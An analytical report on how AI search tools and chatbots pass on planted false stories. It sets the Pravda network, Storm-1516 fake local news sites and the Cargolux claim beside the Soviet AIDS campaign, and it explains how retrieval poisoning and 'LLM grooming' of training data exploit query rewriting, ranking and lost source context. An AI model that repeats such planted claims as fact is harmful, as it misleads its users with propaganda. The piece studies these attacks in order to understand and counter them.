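# How AI search can pass on planted false stories

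## How AI search writes an answer, and what laundering a story means

An AI search tool looks up web pages when a user asks a question and writes an answer from what it finds. ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and the AI Overviews above Google's results all work this way at least some of the time. Almost anyone can publish a web page, so someone who wants a false story repeated can try to put it where such a tool will find it.

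In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked a group of chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had likened Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". According to NewsGuard, the story was based on a fabricated report that imitated the Romanian outlet Digi24 and used an AI-generated recording of Grosu's voice. Euronews (2025) reported that six chatbots, including Claude, Copilot and Perplexity, repeated the story as fact. Several linked to sites in the Pravda network, a Russian operation that runs false news sites.

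One question proves little about how often this happens. A year later, NPR and NewsGuard tested AI tools on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that popular chatbots mostly debunked them. The AI summaries above search results did worse. The Grosu answers still need explaining, starting with what happens between the question and the answer.

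### From question to answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents for a question, puts them in a language model's input, and has the model generate an answer from them. A model that works this way on the open web is called a search-grounded model. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence, in which the system rewrites the question, searches, re-ranks the results, and writes a text with citations.

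Companies disclose little about these steps. Much of the detail below comes from *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026), which put 651 questions about US home internet to the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, 13 times each, through the companies' developer interfaces. For ChatGPT, the researchers could record the searches, the pages returned and the pages the answer cited. The study used small models and commercial questions, so its numbers may not apply to politics or news.

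ChatGPT's model rewrote each question as about four keyword-style queries and kept 43% of the user's words. It added a brand the user had not named to 28% of its queries. Two runs of the same question on the same day shared 2.7% of their queries. Google's AI Overviews also split a complex question into parallel sub-queries and merge the results, a process called "query fan-out", according to Search Engine Journal's summary of a podcast with a Google search director.

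The user's caution can be lost at this point, though no source can be. A question that begins "Is it true that..." may reach the search index as bare keywords. A false premise is more likely to survive. Militarnyi's *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda* reports that NewsGuard asked ten chatbots "Why did Zelenskyy ban Truth Social?", although the app had never been available in Ukraine, and six repeated the ban as fact. Keywords from that question will mostly match pages that assert the ban, because nobody writes about a ban that never happened until somebody has claimed it.

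**Searching.** The tool gets a different list of pages from the one a person would see on Google. Of the pages that ChatGPT's search returned, 97% were missing from Google's top 50 for the same queries, though about half came from websites that did appear there. A page far down Google's results may therefore be near the top of the tool's. The user also loses a cue about the story, because they don't see how many screens of results they would have had to scroll through to find it.

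**Ranking and filtering.** Another component scores the candidates for relevance and, according to Liu and colleagues, for credibility. ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited 3. It cited 43.8% of the pages it ranked first and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. The ranking reduces any information the system has about a source's reliability to a position on a list, and readers may never see the reasons for that position. A rebuttal at rank 15 will probably have no effect on the answer.

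**Selecting passages.** The system then passes text from the chosen pages to the model, often in extracts. An extract can leave out context such as the unfamiliar name of the publication, the other headlines on the site, the lack of a named editor, and sometimes the date. If five sites publish the same text, the copies look like five independent sources in the model's input, a problem called source dependence. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) uses the term "synthetic laundering" for deliberately making one source look like many.

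In the writing step, the model produces one text. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes how users move from choosing among sources to reading a single answer "delivered in one voice". *GEO-Flag* (2026) similarly says that a synthesised answer shows less of the competing sources and where they come from than traditional search does. When the model rewrites its sources, it can drop words like "reportedly" or "a blog claims".

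Chen and Koudas also ran controlled tests of this step. They showed the models eight sources in eight different orders, and ChatGPT's model cited a given source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no such effect. In another test, they hid or revealed the names of brands and publishers in material about five competing products. Revealing the brands shifted ChatGPT's rankings 2.1 times as much as repeating an identical prompt did, and Gemini's 3.3 times as much. For revealing the publishers, the figures were 1.3 and 1.6. The models gave some weight to who had published a text, but not much. This gives little reason to expect that a model will discount an obscure site by itself, although the test covered product rankings and not news.

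**Attaching citations.** Links sometimes restore much of what the earlier steps removed. But *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) points out that a link may not support the sentence beside it. Some tools give no sources, and Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity do not always make clear which part of the answer a source covers, according to *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026). OpenAI warns users that citations "can be incomplete, outdated, or incorrect". Even a correct link identifies only the page that the tool read, not where that page got the story.

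How often an AI search tool cites sources seems to depend on the interface used. Perplexity gave citations for every question that Liu and colleagues asked through its consumer interface. Chen and Koudas used the developer interface and found links in about 4% of its answers. The two teams asked different questions, but such a wide gap probably comes from the interface or from how each team counted.

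### Two routes into an answer

A planted story can reach an answer without any search. Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, and if that text includes planted pages, the model may absorb the story and later repeat it from memory. This route is slow because the planter has to wait for a crawl, a training run and a release. The story also competes with everything else written on the subject. Deleting the page does not remove the story from a model that has already absorbed it.

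The retrieval route uses the live search and works, in Miller's words, "without touching the model at all". It can be quick. On the platforms that cited Liu and colleagues' test posts, the first citation came between 24 hours and a little over five days after publication. But the route works only while the page stays online and the tool keeps finding it.

The routes also interact, because what a model absorbed in training can affect what it searches for. When ChatGPT's model named a brand in answer to a question with search switched off, ChatGPT included that brand in its search queries for the same question in 67% of cases, compared with 11% when the model had not named it. It is an open question whether this holds for political stories as it does for internet providers, but there is no obvious reason why it would not.

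An outside tester usually sees an answer and perhaps some links, which is not enough to tell the routes apart. The tool may not have searched at all. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* explains that ChatGPT can decide whether to search, depending on the question. The tool may also have searched but answered from memory anyway, or drawn on one of the 20 or so pages it consulted but did not cite.

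Chen and Koudas found that in 46% of the cases where ChatGPT mentioned a brand the user had not named, none of the pages it cited named the brand either. They attribute this to the model's memory, and some evidence supports them. Brands that the model named without searching had 5.8 times the odds of being mentioned, compared with other brands that had equal citation support. Pages that ChatGPT did not cite could still account for part of the 46%.

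A tester can best isolate retrieval by planting something that did not exist when the model was trained. Liu and colleagues invented a concept and checked beforehand that none of ten platforms could produce anything substantive about it, so anything they produced afterwards very likely came from the new posts. To isolate memory, a tester can switch search off if the developer allows it. Neither method helps much with a story like the one about Grosu, which was already online when NewsGuard asked about it. In that case, the links to Pravda sites suggest retrieval but don't prove it.

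### What laundering means here

Information laundering, in its general form, means passing a story through intermediaries until its origin is hidden and it looks credible. Adam Klein, a communication scholar, set out a theory of it in 2012, in work on how white-supremacist websites gained an air of legitimacy. His *Hate Speech in the Information Age* (2017) describes search engines, political blogs and social networks that "unwittingly" turn hate speech, "an illegitimate currency", into something people accept as knowledge. The theory therefore included search engines well before they wrote answers.

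In January 2018, Meleshevich and Schafer developed the comparison with money laundering for the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a group that studies foreign interference. They went through it stage by stage, using the stages that banks and investigators call placement, layering and integration.

- In *placement*, a criminal gets dirty money into the financial system. A propagandist posts a story through an account or site that hides who is behind it. Meleshevich and Schafer liken fake accounts to shell companies, and the scattering of one message over hundreds of outlets to "smurfing", the trick of making 50 deposits of $2,000 because a single deposit of $100,000 would attract attention.
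- In *layering*, the money moves between intermediaries until nobody can follow the trail. A story moves through middlemen, or through what the two authors call cascading citations, in which each outlet cites a slightly less reputable one before it.
- In *integration*, the money ends up in an asset that looks legitimate. Trusted outlets, or large numbers of real users, take up the story as their own.

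Media Matters quotes a 2020 report for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, in which Belén Carrasco Rodríguez uses the same stages and adds that the first distortion of a story may be accidental. The comparison with money laundering has limits, because a story, unlike money, stays where it began when others pass it on, and anyone who finds the original page can still trace it.

An AI answer can enter this sequence at more than one point. *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, puts it at the end: a fake witness tells a story, small blogs spread it, careless Western outlets pick it up, and then the AI summary "completes this laundering". By then people have done most of the laundering, and the tool may be citing a respectable newspaper. In the Grosu answers that linked to Pravda sites, the tool seems to have taken the story directly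 from the operation's own pages, in a few seconds and without the series of intermediaries previously needed.

Calling an AI company "unwitting" means only that no one there intends the result. Meleshevich and Schafer similarly note that even a bank with excellent controls can end up moving illicit funds. An unwitting AI company may still have known of the risk or been able to do more about it.

### Four steps, four probabilities

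For an answer to launder a planted story through live search, four things have to happen. The search retrieves the planted page. The answer repeats the page's claim as true. The answer drops the origin, so that a reader cannot see who is behind the story. The reader then believes the claim more than they would have on the site where it first appeared. The chance of all four is a product of conditional probabilities, where the upright bar means "given that":

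P(laundered) = P(retrieved) × P(repeated | retrieved) × P(origin dropped | retrieved, repeated) × P(believed more | retrieved, repeated, origin dropped)

In this example with invented numbers, a thousand people ask a question about which someone has planted a page making a false claim. The search retrieves the page for 20% of them (200 people). In 40% of those cases the answer repeats the claim as true (80), and in 70% of these it doesn't say where the claim came from (56). A quarter of those 56 people come to believe the claim more, which is 14 of the original thousand, or 1.4%.

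Suppose a laboratory gives the planted page directly to the model and correctly reports that the model repeated the claim 40% of the time. That figure is consistent with the 14 in a thousand, but it is equally consistent with 7 people in 100,000, which is the result if the search finds the page only once in a thousand questions. We can't infer the rates of the other steps from a study that measures only one. For a story that reaches the model through training, the first term is the chance that the model absorbed the story, rather than the chance that the search retrieves it.

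Measurements of neighbouring steps can differ widely. Liu and colleagues posted articles about an invented product and included distinctive phrases or numbers as traceable markers. Once a platform had cited one of the posts, 36.4% of its answers from then on linked to a post, but only 4.7% contained a marker. An answer could repeat other parts of a post without its marker, so 4.7% is a lower bound on repetition. Even so, counting citations would have been a poor way to estimate how much of the invented material reached the text.

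The third step requires a judgement about whether an answer that links to its source has still dropped the story's origin. Several of the chatbots that repeated the Grosu story linked to the site they got it from. A strict coder would say that the link showed the origin. Another could say that the answer dropped it, because most readers can't tell from a link to an unfamiliar news site that a Russian influence operation runs the site. Studies that judge this differently will report different rates for identical answers.

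Multiplying one rate from each of four studies is also unsafe. On a subject where little reliable material exists (a data void), a planted page is probably more likely to be retrieved and more likely to be repeated, because little competes with it. Rates measured on different sets of questions don't reflect that connection, so their product can be far too low for the questions someone planting a story would choose.

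## Case histories: from planted newspaper articles to mainstream news

Before search tools wrote answers, anyone planting a false story usually needed a newspaper to print it. The best-documented case is the Soviet campaign to persuade the world that the United States had created AIDS. The KGB, the Soviet security service, ran it with help from allied services. The story went from an anonymous letter in an Indian newspaper in 1983 to American network television in 1987.

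### Operation Denver

In July 1983, *Patriot*, a pro-Moscow newspaper in New Delhi, printed an anonymous letter under the headline "AIDS May Invade India". The writer, supposedly a well-known American scientist, claimed that AIDS came from Pentagon biological weapons experiments and that the Pentagon planned to move the work abroad. The historian Thomas Rid, quoted in East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023), estimated that the letter was about 20% forgery and 80% fact.

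The Soviets chose a foreign paper deliberately. *Soviets Sponsor Spread of AIDS Disinformation* (Bailey, 1987) explains that Western journalists insist on proper sources, so the Soviets often arranged for a communist paper, or one in a developing country, to publish a story first. Soviet media could then cite it. Kathleen Bailey was a US State Department official and so a party to the dispute, but a KGB document supports her account. On 7 September 1985, the KGB sent Bulgarian state security a telegram asking for help with the AIDS campaign and referring to "facts" that had already appeared in the Indian press. The Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”* (Selvage and Nehring, 2019) identifies these facts as the *Patriot* letter, so the KGB was very probably citing a story it had planted itself.

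On 30 October 1985, the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* revived the letter after two years in an article called "Panic in the West", which cited *Patriot* as a source. The American ambassador in Moscow wrote a letter of protest, which the weekly did not print. Few papers elsewhere took up the story because, according to Bailey, most major media knew the Soviet government controlled its press. Soviet outlets ran the allegations at least five times in spring 1986 but convinced few educated readers.

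The campaign lacked a source that editors outside the Soviet bloc would take seriously until Jakob Segal, a retired biologist in East Berlin, became one. He wrote a 52-page paper with his wife Lilli and the chemist Ronald Dehmlow, arguing that American scientists had built the virus at Fort Detrick, an army laboratory in Maryland. Delegates and journalists at the Non-Aligned Movement's summit in Harare, Zimbabwe, received the study as a brochure in August and September 1986, and African newspapers reported it. On 26 October the London *Sunday Express* ran the story, based on an interview with Segal. By Bailey's account, a major wire service picked it up within hours, and major newspapers in over 30 countries published it within weeks. She thought it helped that the *Express* was sometimes described as a right-wing tabloid, and so seemed unlikely to publish Soviet propaganda.

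The story appeared in the *Express* three years and three months after it appeared in *Patriot*. Getting it into a respectable outlet took nearly all of that time, and after that it spread about as fast as news could in 1986.

On 30 March 1987 the CBS Evening News briefly reported the allegation from an Associated Press item. Douglas Selvage says in the MIT Press Reader interview *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign* that CBS did not ask the US government for a response. Two days later the *Canberra Times* ran a short item crediting the claim to a Soviet military bulletin. In *What a Soviet AIDS campaign tells us about disinformation strategies*, Lewis contrasts that item with a May article in *Tharunka*, a Sydney student newspaper, adapted from the West German daily *taz*. The article set out Segal's scientific case and stressed that the East German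 government did not share his opinions at all.

Only the student paper *Tharunka* clearly left out where the story came from. The CBS and *Canberra Times* reports were careless and gave the claim a large audience, but viewers and readers could at least tell that the accusation came from the Soviet Union.

In November 1986 an African government official scolded Bailey, saying the United States had created the virus. When she asked why he thought so, he asked why the story would be "in so many newspapers if it were not true". He was treating copies of one story as separate confirmations of it. He changed his mind after she told him where the story had started and what scientists, including Soviet ones, had said about it.

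The Soviet Union backed away from the campaign after US Secretary of State George Shultz challenged Mikhail Gorbachev about it on 23 October 1987. A week later two Soviet scientists denied in *Izvestiya* that AIDS was man-made, and in 1992 Russia's intelligence service revealed the KGB's role. Even so, the story persisted, and the French edition of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, cited Segal's thesis in February 2018.

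### The dispute over the Stasi

Historians agree that the KGB promoted the story but disagree about how much the Stasi, East Germany's security service, contributed. Two former Stasi officers claimed credit after German reunification. Geissler and Sprinkle's *Disinformation squared* (2013) rejected their claim, concluding that Segal acted without Stasi direction, that the Stasi had difficulty even tracking him, and that its officers "credited themselves with successes they did not achieve".

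Selvage and Christopher Nehring replied with a monograph in 2014. According to their opponents, it portrayed the Stasi as directing Segal, or at least using him, and eventually leading the whole campaign. In *Were our critics right about the Stasi?* (2019), Geissler and Sprinkle answered that three officers in a single section had shown an interest in spreading the myth, and that their efforts were "late, limited, inept, and inconsequential".

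The gap has since narrowed. Selvage (2019), in an article also titled *Operation “Denver”*, limits the Stasi's role in 1985 and 1986 to three tasks: watching Segal, helping to arrange the Harare brochure, and helping certain journalists interview him. In the later interview he still called the role of the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch central, relying on what KGB and Stasi officers had told their Bulgarian counterparts. Geissler and Sprinkle distrust this kind of witness, an officer describing his own work to colleagues. The Stasi's dossier on the operation might have settled the matter, but it disappeared in 1989–90 with about 90% of the branch's records.

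Segal's sincerity matters more to the question of laundering than how large a part the Stasi played. According to East Carolina University, he seems to have believed the theory, and he defended it until he died in 1995. If so, the campaign's most persuasive source was honest. An editor who investigated whether he was a paid agent might have found nothing, so asking a virologist about the theory would have been a better check.

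Some basic facts about the campaign have become distorted in retelling. Popular accounts call it Operation INFEKTION, as does the full title of Boghardt's *Soviet Bloc Intelligence and Its AIDS Disinformation Campaign* (2009). Selvage and Nehring attribute the name to a former Stasi officer whose office was not directly involved. They did not find it in the Bulgarian or East German files on AIDS, where the Stasi's codename is "Denver". In October 2019, a Google search for the wrong name with "AIDS" and "KGB" gave 86,700 results. Accounts also differ on the date and page of the *Patriot* letter. Bailey puts it on the front page on 16 July, while Selvage and Nehring date it 17 July. Geissler and Sprinkle worked from a photocopy with 16 July and pages 2 and 7 handwritten on it.

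### The same method online

Forty years after the *Patriot* letter, *The Nation*, a Nigerian news site, ran a story claiming that Ukraine's first lady, Olena Zelenska, had spent $1 million on Cartier jewellery and got a sales employee fired. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, who study online deception at Clemson University, concluded that Russian operators had invented the story and spread it through what they call narrative laundering. Clemson News' *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian ‘narrative laundering’* reports that they found the operators planting stories on real foreign news sites, creating fake social media accounts, and building entire fake news sites with AI. Linvill compared the campaign with the AIDS letter and said that "the basic strategy is the same".

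The fake sites are the largest change, because they remove the step that held the AIDS story back for three years. In 1986 Rolf Wagenbreth, who ran the Stasi's disinformation department, asked, "What would active measures be without the journalist?", using the Soviet bloc's term for covert influence operations. In *Active Measures*, Rid (2020) dates the change to the rise of social media, which let operators publish, amplify and even test a story without journalists, though journalists still mattered.

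Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, has its own sites that imitate American local newspapers, including the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post", and run partly on AI. In June 2024, Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* reported on a NewsGuard test of ten chatbots. The test used stories that NewsGuard traced to John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive in Moscow. The chatbots often cited his fake local sites as reliable. They presented a wiretap supposedly found at Donald Trump's Mar-a-Lago home and a nonexistent Ukrainian troll factory as real.

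Imitating a local newspaper is clever. People in Flagstaff may know their town has no *Flagstaff Post*, but few people elsewhere would find an unfamiliar local title odd. A model that receives only an extract has even less information for judging the source.

One of Storm-1516's largest successes is a group of stories claiming that Ukrainian officials spent Western aid on yachts, villas and sports cars. In one, President Volodymyr Zelensky buys a superyacht called "My Legacy". Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, writes that these stories reached JD Vance, then a senator, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, and quotes the BBC's finding that powerful members of Congress were repeating the allegations. Several chatbots also repeated them as fact when NewsGuard asked about them. Sadeghi is an editor at NewsGuard, which has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells AI companies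 data for blocking such claims.

The chatbots that repeated the yacht stories cited Russian propaganda sites tied to the operation. By then the stories had been through the full human sequence, from placement to integration, and the chatbots could have picked them up from coverage of the politicians instead. The politicians gave the stories a bigger audience and perhaps prompted more people to ask about them.

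### Newspapers first, chatbots second

In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, social media users claimed that a Chinese cargo plane had switched off its transponder and secretly flown military aid to Iran. They posted a screenshot from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 as evidence. It showed a Cargolux flight, with a plane icon above Iran. Cargolux is a Luxembourg airline in which a Chinese state airline owns a minority stake.

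The claim was false. NewsGuard checked the flight numbers in the screenshots against Flightradar24's own history and found that none of the planes had landed in Iran or crossed its airspace (Talbot and Olson, 2025, *AI False Claims Monitor*). Cargolux and Flightradar24 both denied the story, which *The Telegraph* in Britain and News.com.au in Australia had run. Six days after the claim first appeared online, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about it, and six repeated it as fact.

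In this case, the press made the false claim look credible before any chatbot repeated it. The chatbots' sources could have included a national newspaper and a site that NewsGuard itself gives a trust score of 100 out of 100, so a model that preferred established outlets would have been more likely to get the answer wrong. Two newspapers had repeated the same misreading of one website, and Perplexity's account on X treated their agreement as confirmation, telling users that "multiple credible reports" confirmed the landing. The official who scolded Bailey reasoned in much the same way.

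Talbot and Olson do not identify anyone who planted the Cargolux story, and it may have begun as an honest mistake by someone who did not know how to read a flight map. It is therefore weak evidence about planted stories, but better evidence about how chatbots repeat what newspapers print, since a chatbot that repeats a newspaper's honest mistake would presumably repeat a planted story too.

### An editor and a model at the same link

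A journalist can ask officials whether a document is real. *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987), a State Department report, describes how a West German journalist received a document in 1986 in which the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, supposedly called America's planned missile defences an offensive system. The journalist asked American officials about it, and the US ambassador exposed it as a forgery in the newspaper *Bild*. A chatbot can't telephone an airline to check a story, as Talbot and Olson point out, so it depends on someone else having checked and published the result where its search will find it.

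Editors often fail to use this advantage. CBS did not ask for a response in 1987, and anyone could have looked up the flight history that disproved the Cargolux story. A model can compare many reports in seconds, which works well when the reports are good. When NewsGuard asked chatbots about the massacre in Bucha, Ukraine, all but DeepSeek identified it as a Russian atrocity and rebutted Moscow's denials. Sadeghi found that chatbots generally do well on events that mainstream outlets have covered heavily in several languages. The editor's advantage matters most in the first days of a story, before anyone has published the answer.

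Alfred Lee interviewed Segal for the *Sunday Express*, and Bernhard Huber wrote the article in *Tharunka*. Both papers published under their own names, so readers who felt misled knew whom to blame. *taz* still took responsibility for its article 33 years later, apologising in 2020 for its part in the campaign and saying it had been "guilty of spreading fake news". AI companies attach a general warning that answers may be inaccurate or outdated, but nobody reads each answer before it goes out or puts their name to it.

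Newspapers have a poor record of getting corrections to readers. *Taz* published an interview with Segal on 18 February 1987 and, ten days later, an interview with Meinrad Koch under a headline saying that HIV was not a product of genetic engineering. A regular reader of *taz* had a fair chance of seeing both. *Tharunka* still argued Segal's case in May. The State Department concluded in its report that a refutation attracts less interest than the forgery did and rarely undoes the damage.

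Once a denial is online and the search finds it, a search-grounded model may give the next person who asks a better answer, without any editor having to admit a mistake. But someone who asked the day before receives no correction and has no reason to ask again, even though the tool might no longer give the same answer.

The AIDS story took three years and eight months to get from *Patriot* to CBS, while the Cargolux story took at most six days to get from a social media post to six chatbots. This comparison exaggerates AI's contribution, because newspapers and a wire service spread the AIDS story around the world in hours and weeks once the *Express* had printed it. Most of the time saved comes from cheap online publishing. The AI tool saves the time spent waiting for an editor's decision.

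### Where the comparison fails

A chatbot usually gives its answer to one person, whereas a newspaper's readers all see the same story and can discuss it, complain about it and show it to an expert. Sadeghi notes that with a chatbot there is "no post to flag" and no engagement figures that would let an outsider estimate how many people saw the claim. The nearest Cold War parallel is what the State Department called a "silent" forgery, a document that operators showed privately to a foreign official. The department considered these forgeries especially damaging because the victim might never learn of them and so could not refute them.

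Some chatbot answers are public, such as those from the Perplexity and Grok accounts on X, which both wrongly confirmed the Cargolux story. NewsGuard has also documented Chinese and Russian state media citing chatbots' answers to support claims that had little other evidence. A chatbot's answer can then become a source for the next article, much as *Patriot* was for *Literaturnaya Gazeta*.

An AI search tool also writes a new answer to each question, so planting a story in its sources makes the story more likely to appear in each answer but doesn't guarantee it. Five of the 11 chatbots did not repeat the Cargolux claim. An answer may also rebut the story, so that planting it leads to the user seeing a correction. The *Sunday Express* could not leave out or rebut a story it had already printed.

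Case histories can't show how likely a planted story is to spread, because they mostly cover stories that did. The failures on record are mostly ones that someone exposed. In April 1987, for example, the Athens newspaper *I Proti* published a forged State Department cable about Cyprus. The US embassy denounced it at once, and few outside the left-wing press took any notice. Plants that were ignored leave little for historians to find, and there may have been many more of them.

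It is also hard to judge from the outside how far a campaign succeeded. In 1983, some gay Americans accused their government of creating AIDS, independently of the KGB, so not everyone who came to believe the claim was misled by the KGB's campaign. Selvage and Nehring suggest treating "Fort Detrick" as a tracer, because the KGB's version popularised that detail, but even this indicates only an indirect influence. Publicity can also magnify an operation's effect. In a passage quoted in a Russia Matters review, Rid argues that the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll company active around the 2016 US election, produced less than 0.05% of election-related posts on Twitter, and that the mainstream press's overreaction "generated the actual effect".

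The *Patriot* letter was itself a failed plant for more than two years. If the KGB had not gone back to it in 1985, it would probably be an oddity in an Indian newspaper archive, and nobody would count it as a failed attempt.

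## What the operators wrote and built

Historians know what the KGB intended with its AIDS story partly because one of its telegrams survived in Bulgarian files. People who study current campaigns mostly have to infer the operators' intentions from their websites, though they also have a few public remarks and, since June 2026, leaked planning files from a Moscow contractor. This evidence is enough to conclude that some operators now write for machines as well as for people, but it is much less useful for judging whether the machines repeat the stories.

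### The Pravda network

In late 2023 VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, investigated a news site called pravda-fr.com and linked it to 192 others through shared server addresses, page templates and icons. VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) gave the network its other name and described how it had grown. The oldest 147 sites are named after Russian and Ukrainian places, and the first dates from 2013. Another 41, for Russian speakers in Ukraine, appeared after the 2022 invasion. The last five, the original Pravda sites, began publishing in French, German, Polish, Spanish and English in the summer of 2023. Researchers disagree about which of these sites belong to the "Pravda network", so they give founding dates ranging from 2013 to 2023.

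The second part of *Portal Kombat* (2024) traced the sites to TigerWeb, a web development company in Crimea run by Yevgeny Shevchenko. TigerWeb sells search engine optimisation, which means getting pages to rank high in search results. VIGINUM suspected that the company was working for a client but could not identify one.

The network's software copies all its articles from pro-Russian Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, and translates them where necessary. This can produce odd results, such as the French site calling Catherine Colonna, then France's foreign minister, "The Column". As much as 75% of the material comes from Telegram, according to CEDMO, a Central European research hub that examined 4.3 million articles. Much of the rest comes from outlets such as TASS and RT, which several Western governments have sanctioned or restricted. The French site showed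 its source at the bottom of each article, where a careful reader could find it but an extract might not include it.

By early 2025 the network had 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries, according to *“Pravda” Network* by CheckFirst, a Finnish company that tracks it. Some sites are about NATO and Emmanuel Macron, and others are in Catalan, Galician and Basque, though the Basque site seemed to have no news about the Basques.

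The often-quoted figure of 3.6 million articles for 2024 is extrapolated from a small sample. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) took ten sites at random and counted the articles each published in 48 hours in January or early February 2025. The average was 213.4 per site. Across the network's 97 sites, that makes about 20,700 articles every two days, slightly more than the 20,273 printed in the report, and either number comes to over 3.6 million a year. One Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the articles in the sample. The sample did not include the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in two days, so the true rate may have been higher.

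News reports then presented this projected rate as the network's actual output for 2024. Meduza (2025) did so while also citing NewsGuard's finding that chatbots repeated the network's narratives in 33% of responses. The real total for 2024 was probably lower. CheckFirst and DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics lab, collected the articles through the sites' own web interface, and DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* gives a total of 3.7 million from 2023 to April 2025. Seven months later, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group on extremism and disinformation, put the total at 5.8 million in *Link by link* (2025). If the two totals cover the same sites, the network added 2.1 million articles in those months, or 3.6 million a year, so the projection seems to have been about right for 2025.

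### Sites that hardly anyone reads

The site aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, and the average visit lasted 29 seconds. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight followers or fewer. The sites had no search box, and scrolling down the homepage sometimes failed. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the most likely audience was search crawlers and the scrapers that collect text for training language models. It named the technique LLM grooming, meaning the mass publication of content for language models to absorb through training or search. It said the operators may also have wanted to saturate the web so that people come across the material somewhere, or to make one claim seem to come from many places. It described the network as "not necessarily effective".

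The inference is reasonable, but a site without readers may simply be a bad site. TigerWeb was already mass-producing news portals nine years before ChatGPT came out, registering 25 of them on a single day in December 2013. One of the early sites, crimea-news.com, has more than 16,000 followers on the Russian social network VK. The newer sites may be the same cheap product, launched in countries where nobody wanted it. A contractor paid for volume would have little reason to care whether anyone read them.

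Ordinary search optimisation also explains a good deal. VIGINUM found that the French site was not among the first Google results for "France Ukraine", but that it came top for "leader palestine syndicate" in October 2023. Narrow queries like this are the easiest to rank highly for because few pages compete for them. They also resemble the keyword queries that AI search tools generate. A site built in 2023 to draw chance visitors from Google would therefore be fairly well placed to appear in a chatbot's search results in 2025, whether or not its owners had thought of that.

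The network's timing fits live search better than training. Maldita.es' *History of the expansion of the Russian Pravda network in Spain* (2025) found that the network's Spanish sites published the most posts on 28 April 2025, the day of Spain's national blackout. Same-day publication makes no difference to a training run months later, whereas someone asking a chatbot why the lights went out might well get a page published that afternoon. But software that copies Telegram channels will post most when the channels do, so the peak may not reflect anyone's decision.

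*Pravda in the pipeline* (DFRLab, 2026) also gives some evidence about training. DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train models on, and found 37 articles from the main English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site publishes a sitemap, a list of its pages that helps crawlers find them, but most commercial websites do the same. DFRLab thinks these pages will almost certainly skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That seems too confident, because each monthly release of the archive has about two billion pages, and 40,000 is 0.002% of that. The share will be much higher on a subject like Ukrainian politics, but developers also filter pages and remove duplicates before training, and Pravda consists almost entirely of duplicates.

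DFRLab could not test the point directly, because the training data for the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed. It tested older propaganda instead, giving the model an article's opening sentence to see whether it would produce the rest. The model completed an RT article about American "biolabs" in Ukraine almost word for word. It could not do this for articles from Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of that site's pages, so getting into the archive is not enough for a model to reproduce an article. Common Crawl saved many sites in a Chinese network called Glassbridge without their text, because the text loads through a script that the crawler does not run. The people who built those sites were probably not thinking about crawlers.

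John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow behind the fake local newspapers, has said openly that he wants to influence AI. He told a conference there that "the more diverse this information is", the more it influences training "and the future AI", as The Decoder reported. This is good evidence that a propagandist had the idea, but weak evidence about Pravda, which is a different set of sites. His advice to diversify also doesn't fit Pravda, which publishes the same text dozens of times. And he had an obvious interest in telling a Moscow audience that his kind of work could change the world's AI.

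### Links from other websites

Search engines treat a link from one site to another as a sign that the second is relevant and trustworthy. Links can therefore raise a Pravda page in the results even if nobody clicks on them, and even if the linking page calls the story false.

ISD found 919 outside websites that linked to the network between July 2024 and July 2025. It examined one page from each of the 303 that published in English. On 81% of those pages, the writer treated the Pravda article as credible and did not mention where it came from. On another 11%, the writer said only that it was Russian, and on 3%, the writer explained that it belonged to an influence operation. On the remaining 5%, the link was somewhere marginal, such as a comment section. More than three quarters of the sites published commentary, from personal blogs to large partisan sites, but *The Atlantic*, *Politico*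 and *Forbes* also linked to the network as if it were an ordinary source.

Pravda copies true reports along with false ones, so the 81% does not measure how often pages spread falsehoods. A writer who took an accurate quotation from Pravda without checking the site could be counted with one who repeated an invented story. ISD reports that the uncritical pages drew more than 22,000 engagements on social media, against about 9,500 for pages that explained the network. But there were about 245 uncritical pages and only about nine explanatory ones, so the average explanatory page drew more than ten times as many engagements. The larger total therefore doesn't show that readers prefer the uncritical pages.

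Some of these links are on Wikipedia, which both search engines and AI developers rely on heavily. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), written with CheckFirst, counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. These totals overstate the problem. Nearly four fifths of the links were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions, and the English edition had 133. Most links pointed to crimea-news.com, the old regional portal, not the newer sites for Western readers. In the Ukrainian edition, many of the articles containing the links document Russian attacks and losses, so they are unlikely to serve the Kremlin's aims.

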